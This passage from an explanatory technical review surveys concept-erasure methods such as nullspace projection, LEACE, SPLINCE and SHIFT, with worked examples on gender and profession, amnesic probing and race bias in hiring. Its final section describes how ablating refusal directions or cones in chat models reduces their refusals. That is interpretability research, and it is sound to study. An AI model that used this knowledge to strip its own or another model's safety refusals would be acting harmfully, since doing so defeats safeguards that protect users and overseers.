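Under these assumptions, the probe with the largest margin always gives the task coordinates some weight. The proof starts from the concept-only probe and tilts it by a small angle θ towards the task coordinates. For the nearest examples, the tilt multiplies the concept's contribution to the margin by cos θ, which reduces it by a fraction of about θ²/2. The tilt also adds a contribution from the task coordinates proportional to sin θ, or about θ, so for a small enough angle the gain is larger than the loss. The other examples start far enough from the boundary that a slight tilt doesn't bring them within the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the concept-only probe.

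The fourth assumption covers only the nearest examples, so a few of them can tilt the probe even if task and concept are unrelated in the rest of the data. When the concept has a single coordinate, Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The table lists six example kinds of biography in which the gender coordinate varies in strength, as it might if some biographies contain more clues to gender than others. The last two columns show the results of ablating along (0.6, 0.8) and then applying a profession classifier that outputs "professor" when the task coordinate is positive.

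| Biography | Activation | Distance from boundary, probe (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, probe (0.6, 0.8) | After ablating (0.6, 0.8) | Profession answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | Professor |
| Male professor, more clues | (1, 2) | 2 | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | Nurse |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | (−1.84, 1.38) | Nurse |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.4 | (−0.16, 0.12) | Nurse |
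| Female nurse, more clues | (−1, −2) | 2 | 2.2 | (0.32, −0.24) | Professor |
| Female professor | (1, −2.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | (1.84, −1.38) | Professor |

Both probes classify everyone's gender correctly, but the margin is 1 for the clean probe and 1.4 for the slanted one. No direction has a larger margin than (0.6, 0.8), so training would find this probe.

### How the projection introduces the shortcut

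Before the ablation, the profession classifier labeled all six kinds correctly without using gender. Afterwards, it labels the male professor at (1, 2) a nurse. Changing only his gender would give the activation (1, −2), which the ablation moves to (1.6, −1.2), and the label would be "professor". In general, the ablation replaces the task coordinate *t* with 0.64*t* − 0.48*c*, where *c* is the concept coordinate, so a classifier that uses only the first coordinate now depends partly on gender. This dependence is opposite to the original stereotype because it makes men less likely to be labeled professors.

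Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. The first projection mixes task and concept features, and later projections cannot undo the mixing. In the extreme case, the probe gives weight only to task features, so the projection damages those features and leaves the concept features unchanged.

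Each direction the method removes also shortens the activations. In the two-coordinate example, one projection leaves all the activations on a single line. Suppose 90% of people fit the pattern and half of those have the stronger clues. Classifying gender by a cut-off at zero on that line is then still correct 55% of the time. A second probe could therefore beat chance, and removing its direction would leave every activation at (0, 0), which would erase the information about profession too.

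Adversarial removal, an alternative to projection, trains the representation so that a task classifier succeeds on it while a concept probe fails. Kumar and colleagues prove that a representation that depends on the concept can give the task classifier a larger margin than a clean one that doesn't, while the probe's accuracy is equally low on both. Under some further assumptions, the representation that depends on the concept also scores better on the combined training objective.

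### Removing a concept from classifiers that never used it

These proofs concern separate coordinates and a fixed encoder, which real models need not have. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on four datasets without imposing those assumptions:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" |
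| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | The writer's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | The writer's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three real datasets and summed pretrained word vectors for the synthetic one. They made versions of each dataset in which the task label and concept label agreed at different rates, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

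Their main test starts with a clean classifier, one that does not use the concept. They train it on examples that all have the same value of the concept, such as only sentence pairs without negation words, so the concept can't help. A good removal method should not change this classifier's answers. They then apply nullspace projection and keep the classifier frozen.

On the synthetic text, task accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and it fell sooner when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, accuracy ended at chance for every version with any correlation, and on the two Twitter datasets it ended below 60%.

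A common safeguard is to stop projecting once task accuracy drops. On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues could test this by changing a sentence's length and measuring how far the classifier's predicted probability moved. With 80% agreement, the probability moved by about 25 percentage points at the iteration where accuracy began to drop, so stopping there would have kept a classifier that relied on length more than the original did. Accuracy drops too late to serve as a warning. In the table above, for example, the classifier still gets the male professor at (1, 1) right although his score has fallen from 1 to 0.16.

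Most real concepts are harder to edit than sentence length. For those, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score based on the minority group, the examples that break the correlation:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|

Acc_f is the accuracy of the classifier under test, and Acc_clean is the accuracy of a clean classifier. The biography classifier described at the start classified about 24.5% of female professors and male nurses correctly. If a clean classifier got 98%, the score would be 1 − 0.245/0.98 = 0.75. On the synthetic text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing sentence length.

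However, the score doesn't distinguish reliance on the concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random labels half the minority examples correctly and would score 0.49 here, even though it ignores its input. The score also can't be computed when the correlation is perfect, because there are no minority examples. In that case, a training subset with only one gender would contain only one profession, so nobody could train the clean classifier either.

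Adversarial removal did no better. It lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to a clean MultiNLI classifier, the classifier's score rose after a few rounds of training.

Clean classifiers collapse partly because erasure methods are designed to make a concept unrecoverable. When gender correlates with profession, making gender unrecoverable damages even a classifier that ignores it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 professors and 1,000 nurses. Nullspace projection removes directions until its probes can no longer predict gender, but with correlated labels the probes can use profession to predict it, so the method removes information about profession too. This is a mistake if the goal is to stop a model from using gender, though someone who wants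 to hide gender from an observer may accept the damage.

### What remains of amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues' test on BERT, amnesic probing, treats a drop in accuracy after a concept is removed as evidence that the model used it. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers are a counterexample, because they did not use the concept but still lost accuracy when nullspace projection removed it.

Some of the damage comes from the number of directions that nullspace projection removes. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, the procedure called for removing 820 directions to eliminate grammatical dependencies, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy was 4.67% after that removal, the same as after removing 820 random directions.

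Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's average and the average of all the other classes. LEACE is the least-change linear erasure method described earlier. The words in BERT's input were not masked, and its accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. The last column shows the results of giving back the correct labels, a check also used in the original study.

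| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | After returning the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | Nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
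| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | Nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

For dependencies and the 45 tags, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with nullspace projection, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. The effects were also much smaller than with nullspace projection. For the 12 tags, LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while nullspace projection lowered it by 21.

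Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the missing property causes the drop. Their repair deals with the excess directions but doesn't address the objection about correlation, because the correlation also skews a difference of averages. A model that never used the concept can still pass both of their controls.

In the example of the six biographies, the profession classifier ignored gender, but after the ablation it misclassifies two of the six kinds, so accuracy drops. Removing one random direction would do almost nothing in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the first control passes. The second control gives the classifier each person's gender as an extra input *s*, equal to 1 for men and −1 for women. The ablation left the quantity 0.8*t* − 0.6*c*, and a retrained classifier that adds 1.35*s* to it gets all six kinds right again. The gender labels restore accuracy because they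 help the classifier separate profession from gender in the mixture that the ablation created. Someone using amnesic probing would therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

When a property correlates with the task, a drop in accuracy after removing it is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the property. Finding no drop, as with phrase boundaries in BERT, is somewhat more informative, although a projection could remove something the model uses without changing enough answers to noticeably lower accuracy.

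### Data in which the concept varies on its own

The simplest remedy is to estimate the concept's direction from data in which the concept does not correlate with the task. In the first example, if κ is 0.5, the difference of averages is exactly (0, 1), and ablating that direction leaves every task coordinate unchanged.

When the fine-tuning set contains enough exceptions to the pattern, developers can use the set itself to find the concept's direction. Kumar and colleagues build clean probes by training only on examples with the same task label. Every professor in the table has a task coordinate of 1, so a gender probe trained only on professors can't use profession to predict gender, and it learns the direction (0, 1). This method leaves a smaller sample. If 1% of 10,000 biographies break the pattern, only about 100 male nurses and female professors are available.

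If the concept and the task always occur together in the fine-tuning data, the data for estimating the concept's direction have to come from somewhere else, such as biographies from other occupations or, for a persona, text that the original model produces before fine-tuning. The new data must express the concept in the same way as the fine-tuning data, because a direction estimated from pronouns may miss a model's response to first names. New data can also introduce their own correlation, for instance if one persona's texts are all longer than the others.

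Counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the concept, control for this more tightly. In the table's coordinates, the male professor at (1, 2) and his female counterpart at (1, −2) differ by (0, 4), so profession cancels even if every professor in the fine-tuning set is a man. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives a direction for the concept.

Kumar and colleagues suggest using the pairs in training, by penalising the model when it represents the two texts in a pair differently. If the pairs are good, the penalty won't remove task features and shouldn't harm a clean classifier. They add that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept.

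Writing good pairs is the hard part. Swapping "he" for "she" is easier than changing a writer's apparent intent without changing the task. The educational control for insecure code nearly achieves the latter by keeping the code and changing the reason for the request. Language models can also do some of the editing, and Ravuru and Srivastava used them to edit suspect cues in sentence pairs. But the models' errors could be systematic. If a model makes a nurse's job sound more senior whenever it rewrites the biography as a man's, the difference between the two texts will again contain some information about profession.

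### Preserving the task's covariance with SPLINCE

Another approach keeps the correlated data and adds a constraint to the erasure. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE, a projection that prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept while leaving the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. They prove that it is the only solution that meets both conditions with the smallest change to the activations. The projection is oblique, meaning that the directions it removes are not at right angles to those it keeps. In their experiments, SPLINCE preserved task information better than earlier methods on benchmarks that included *Bias in Bios*.

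The first example, with all coordinates equal to 1 or −1, is small enough to work out. Write ρ = 2κ − 1 for the correlation between profession and gender. LEACE and SPLINCE then give

LEACE: (t, c) → (t − ρc, 0)

SPLINCE: (t, c) → [(t − ρc) / (1 − ρ²)] · (1, ρ)

Both results average zero for men and zero for women. LEACE multiplies the covariance between the task coordinate and profession by 1 − ρ², and SPLINCE divides by the same factor to restore it. The task coordinates of professors become:

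| Share that fits the pattern | Man, LEACE | Woman, LEACE | Man, SPLINCE | Woman, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 87.5% | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 50 |

When 99% of the biographies are of male professors or female nurses, LEACE leaves almost nothing to distinguish the two groups. SPLINCE keeps them distinguishable by moving the exceptions, female professors and male nurses, very far out. This 1% accounts for half of the preserved covariance, so a few mislabelled biographies could change the projection considerably.

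When the concept and task labels match in 100% of training examples, SPLINCE has no solution. The activations have the same covariance with both labels, and no projection can both set that covariance to zero and preserve it. LEACE still has a solution, but it maps every training example to (0, 0).

SPLINCE also doesn't stop a classifier from using gender. It preserves covariance, which protects only the average relation between activations and the task label. At 87.5%, changing a professor from a man to a woman moves the task coordinate from 0.57 to 4 after the erasure, whereas the same change had no effect on it before. For a professor whose gender coordinate is 2, t − ρc is −0.5, so the classifier answers "nurse".

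The benefit also depends on whether and how the classifier is retrained afterwards. In the example, both methods keep only t − ρc, at different scales. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights can make the same predictions from either. This is also true in larger spaces, because SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions, so a linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. SPLINCE can make a difference when the classifier stays frozen, as when a language model's later layers are left unchanged, or when such a penalty makes scale matter.

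This is probably why Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found almost no difference between the two methods on four datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of task label and concept value that the classifier handles worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background of a picture usually matches the kind of bird.

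| | Waterbirds | *Bias in Bios* | Tweets | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Separation, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Separation, then SPLINCE | 74.2% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

Erasure helped the worst group on the tweets but badly hurt it on Waterbirds and the biographies. The last two rows add a step in which Pont and Garth train a transformation of the activations before erasing the concept. The transformation reduces what they call interference, the share of the task's recoverability lost when LEACE erases the concept. With this step, both erasure methods did better on every dataset, while the amount of concept information left, as measured by a linear probe, was similar. On the online comments, a version of their method that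 performs the erasure itself did about as well as the best alternative when the concept and task labels were uncorrelated, and up to 7.25 points better when the labels agreed 80% of the time.

*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) instead protects other information by restricting each edit to the region that activations of natural inputs occupy. This improved the trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping other information. But the edits still follow a classifier trained to predict the concept. An edit meant to change gender could turn the activation for a typical male professor into one for a typical female nurse, which would stay within the natural region but also change the profession.

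Separating the task from the concept before erasure also requires examples where their labels disagree. If the labels always agree, erasing one removes exactly as much of the other, so the interference is 100% under every transformation and training can't reduce it. If every example in a fine-tuning set comes from the same persona, developers can't find the persona's direction from the labels and need counterfactual pairs or outside data.

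## Removing a spurious feature from a trained classifier

A person can often separate gender from profession by looking at what each part of the model responds to, even when the labels don't distinguish them. Marks and colleagues built a repair method on this idea, called Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). This is the most favourable case for removal because the classifier has already learned the wrong rule, the concept is easy to recognise, and the researchers only have to switch it off.

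### How SHIFT works

The classifier is logistic regression on activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the tokens of a biography. Pythia stays frozen.

1. *Train on the ambiguous set.* The classifier sees only male professors and female nurses, and learns mostly gender.

2. *Rewrite the activations as latents.* Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE writes an activation as x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε. Here fᵢ is how active latent *i* is, vᵢ is its direction, *b* is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because the sum includes ε, nothing changes until someone edits a latent.

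3. *Find the latents that affect the answer.* A latent's effect is the change in the classifier's log loss when fᵢ becomes 0. Running the model once per latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between fᵢ and 0. They kept 67 latents.

4. *Judge each latent.* For every latent, a person read the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large general text collection, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was off. One latent responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", so it had to go. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so it stayed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.

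5. *Ablate.* They set those 55 latents to 0. This subtracts fᵢvᵢ, the amount that the SAE attributes to the latent, and can leave some of the activation's component along vᵢ in place.

6. *Retrain, if needed.* They fitted the logistic regression again on the same ambiguous set.

No step uses gender labels or any examples of male nurses from the dataset. The method does depend on outside data, because the SAEs were trained on about two billion tokens of the Pile, where gender and profession presumably vary independently enough to end up in different latents.

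Marks and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on the same balanced set as the original. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
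| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The concept bottleneck gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's activation and those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so a person chooses which information to keep rather than which to remove. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set. One skyline uses the balanced set to pick the 55 latents that contribute most to predicting gender, and the other picks 55 neurons in the same way. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

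Human judgement did as well as the labels here, since SHIFT matches the feature skyline on profession and gender. (The skyline's worst-group figure is hard to interpret. Combined with its other two figures, it would put another of the four equal groups above 100%.)

The first two columns show that the improvement came from female professors and male nurses. Accuracy on this group rose from about 24% to 84%, while accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to about 92%. Retraining then raised both, to about 91% and 95%.

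Gender still predicted profession in the ambiguous set, so the retrained classifier could have used any traces of gender that the ablation had missed. When Belrose and colleagues refitted an occupation classifier after LEACE, most of the gender gap came back. This did not happen in SHIFT, perhaps because nurses and professors are easy to tell apart by other words.

### Deleting the words instead

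*Bias in Bios* may be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, compares ablating different subsets of the 55 latents. Ten of them are in the embedding layer, where activations depend only on the current token. Ablating those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

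If SHIFT works mostly by hiding individual words, deleting those words should be enough. The post describes removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a classifier on the ambiguous set. With activations from layer 1, the classifier reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from layer 4, which SHIFT used, it reached only 86.5%. A developer who had only the ambiguous set could not have measured which layer was better.

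This seems to conflict with De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that deleting gendered words left much of the gender gap in place. But their classifiers had to choose among 28 occupations, many of them much harder to tell apart than nurse and professor, so weaker clues to gender could still affect the predictions.

One clear advantage of SHIFT over a word list is that a person reading the latents can discover an unexpected shortcut. But SHIFT could fail where deleting words fails if it succeeded on the biographies because it amounts to deleting words. The post recommends testing it on concepts that matter for safety, such as whether the reward model that scores a language model's answers during training gives higher scores to correct answers or flattering ones.

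### Larger models need the retraining

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the biography experiment on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also introduced CircuitLasso, which finds the relevant latents with less computation. CircuitLasso fits a linear classifier to the SAE latents at one layer, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and switches off those related to gender. On the 9B model, this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the person's time.

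| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Linear probe on SAE latents | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
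| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

On Pythia, ablation alone produced most of the improvement. On the Gemma models it helped much less, and most of the improvement came from retraining the last layer. Ablation had nearly removed the Gemma classifiers' dependence on gender (with SHIFT on the 2B model, accuracy at predicting gender was 51.6%), but it had left them poor at recognising professions.

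One likely reason is that a classifier that learned mostly gender has little other information to use once gender is removed, and only training can teach it to use profession instead. Another is that its cut-off may now be in the wrong place. Setting a latent to 0 removes its average contribution to the score as well as its variation, and the cut-off was set with that contribution included. If the gender column has the same meaning as in the earlier table, SHIFT's figures for the 2B model imply that accuracy was 43.7% on one of the two exceptional groups, female professors or male nurses, and about 99% on the other. A classifier that now favours one profession for everybody would produce this pattern.

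The simpler methods also did well. On the 9B model, the concept bottleneck came within 1.3 points of retrained SHIFT on profession and did slightly better on the worst group.

### Turning the repair into a benchmark

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used SHIFT to evaluate SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Removing gender from a classifier should do less damage to its profession predictions if the SAE gives gender its own latents than if its latents mix gender with profession.

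To run the test on many SAEs, they had to replace the human judge. They ranked latents by attribution score,

I = (d · P)(ā₊ − ā₋)

where *d* is the latent's direction, *P* contains the weights of a probe, and ā₊ and ā₋ are the latent's average activity on texts with and without the concept. A latent scores highly if it points where the probe looks and is more active when the concept is there. In one version, the probe is the biased classifier and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decides which of the top latents are unrelated to profession. A faster version skips the judge and ranks latents with a probe trained on gender labels. The scores before and after filtering by the judge correlated at 0.81.

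The benchmark then ablates the chosen latents and computes

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

from the accuracies on profession after ablation, before ablation and for an oracle. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. For the original SHIFT experiment without retraining, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and for the neuron skyline it is 0.44.

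Karvonen and colleagues found that the score distinguished newer SAE designs from the standard one and rose during SAE training. They added a test called targeted probe perturbation for datasets with several classes and no spurious correlation. In this test, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for the others. *SAEBench* (2025), a wider suite of SAE tests, includes both tests.

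The score is a poor measure of whether a classifier has stopped using gender, because it measures only accuracy on profession. SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B would score 0.13, even though the classifier's answers hardly followed gender any more. The faster version also loses SHIFT's advantage of not needing labels for the unwanted concept. And as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the benchmark, it omits the step that mattered most on the Gemma models, retraining the biased classifier after the ablation.

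Scores in later work can be very low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs on Pythia-70M and ablated the 20 latents most related to gender. Their best method, in which each SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, scored between 0.013 and 0.066 on four pairs of professions. One larger SAE with the same total number of latents scored between 0.006 and 0.047. A score of 0.066 would amount to about two points on a gap of 31 points, like the one in the original experiment.

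Averaging eight independently trained SAEs did worse, scoring 0.003 to 0.021. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that such an ensemble contains many near-copies of the same gender latents, so removing 20 leaves others in place. The test setup may also matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the usual version as using two datasets and the top ten latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the existing tests on language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

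### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Language models that make decisions in words allow a better test of whether a model uses a concept. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked models whether to interview a job applicant, changing only the name on a real résumé to suggest a different race or gender. Any systematic difference in interview rates therefore shows that the model used the name.

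All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. In a simple setting this worked, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of a company's name and culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The differences consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

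To remove them, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios and computed the average activations for each group at each layer. They divided the difference between the averages by each coordinate's standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector *u*. Then they edited every activation *v* as the model ran:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along *u*. If the averages are 3 and 1, the edit sets the component to 2 for every input. Ordinary ablation would set it to 0, which may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. Both edits remove all variation along *u* and differ only by the constant vector *bu*. This constant mattered for the Gemma-3 models, which ordinary ablation damaged so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

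With the edit for race and gender at every layer and token, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points. The cost in general ability, measured by accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, depended on the model:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
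| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also reduced bias when résumés signalled race through college affiliation instead of names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the same edit greatly reduced the difference. The researchers acknowledge that colleges differ in more than race, but it would be odd for an edit to a race direction to remove a preference unrelated to race. This is good evidence that one direction can cover several encodings of a concept, though it may not always do so. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits to a race subspace in two smaller models roughly halved the bias and generalised poorly to new prompt templates.

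Equal interview rates do not quite prove that race has no effect on the models' decisions. If changing the names turned five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections, the rates would be equal even though ten decisions depended on the name. Counting the decisions that change with the name would show whether this happens.

### A known concept in a frozen model

Race and gender are unusually easy concepts to target. Karvonen and Marks had labelled examples of both, and anyone reading the passages that most strongly activate a latent can recognise words like "she" and "husband". The persona behind insecure code is harder to identify. A latent that responds to hidden security flaws could represent the task, the malicious persona or both, and a human rater would have no obvious right answer. Even for gender, Claude's ratings of latents agreed only moderately with human ratings,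 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These experiments also leave little opportunity for the removed concept to be restored. In Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, the probe takes the edited activations directly as input, so no later layer can rebuild the concept. In the hiring experiments, there are later layers, but the edit resets the component along *u* at each one.

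The language model's weights never change after the removal. Only SHIFT and CircuitLasso do any further training, and they train just one linear layer. That layer can put more weight on traces of gender that remain in the activations, but it cannot make Pythia or Gemma compute new ones. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, changes the layers that compute the activations, so the model can come to represent gender along directions that nobody has ablated.

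## How many directions and components carry one concept

Even in a frozen model, ablation can miss part of a concept. The argument for ablation assumes that the directions researchers find cover every encoding of the concept, and this can be false in four ways:

- The concept fills a subspace of several dimensions, and the researchers remove only some of them.
- Different kinds of the concept have their own directions, and the researchers find only some of them.
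- Two directions affect the output independently, so removing one leaves the other at full strength.
- A backup component does little until the main one is gone, then takes over.

The best-studied case is refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline some requests. Refusal is a behaviour rather than a spurious feature of a dataset, but the same geometric questions apply to it.

### One direction or a cone

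In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction governs refusal. They computed this direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them refuse less often.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They looked for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it reduces refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. They found whole cones of such directions. For basis vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, a cone contains every combination

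λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The researchers tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. Cones with more dimensions contained more weak directions, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

The models may still read refusal from fewer than five dimensions. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, and a request produces the activation (1, 1). Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model no longer refuses. Ablating (0, 1) has the same effect. Ablating a direction between these two, at an angle θ from (1, 0), leaves a sum of 1 − sin 2θ, which is never above 1. Adding any of these directions raises the sum. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore stops the refusal when ablated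 and pushes the model towards refusing when added, although the model reads only the direction (1, 1).

The difference appears on stronger inputs. If the activation is (2, 2), ablating (1, 0) leaves a sum of 2 and the model still refuses, while ablating (1, 1) leaves a sum of 0. Ablating directions at the edge of the cone stops working first, as it also did in Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments. An ablation that works on typical inputs may therefore have removed a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses.

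Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest subspace that controls refusal. They define a behaviour's dimension as the number of subspace dimensions beyond which control over it stops improving. By this test, safety refusals in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have one dimension. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. This agrees with the example above and makes the single-direction account compatible with the cones.

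The results changed when the models were instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. In Llama, with one extraction method, adding dimensions beyond the third made little difference, yet ablation still failed to suppress the refusals. In Qwen, ablation affected the refusals but also made the answers incoherent. Finding that extra dimensions add little is therefore not enough to show that a subspace covers a concept, because the extraction method may have missed other useful directions.

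### Different directions for different kinds

The subspace for safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals, so these models seem to represent refusal in more than one way. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information and of requests for things the model cannot do. They estimated a direction for each kind as a difference of averages. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, though several pairs were close to 0.

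If an activation lies entirely along one direction, ablating a second direction at cosine *c* to the first leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activation's component along the first. That fraction is 84% at a cosine of 0.4 and 64% at 0.6.

Adding any of the eleven directions, one for each kind of refusal, increased refusals by similar amounts, but the wording differed. Some directions produced requests for clarification, others moral judgements or reminders that the model is not human. The directions differed more in how many refusals were removed by ablating them. On a shared test set, ablating the direction for a single kind removed between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds removed 81%. The mixed direction also had the broadest effect in the other two models, although in Qwen one of the single-kind directions removed 74%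 of refusals, compared with 87% for the mixed direction.

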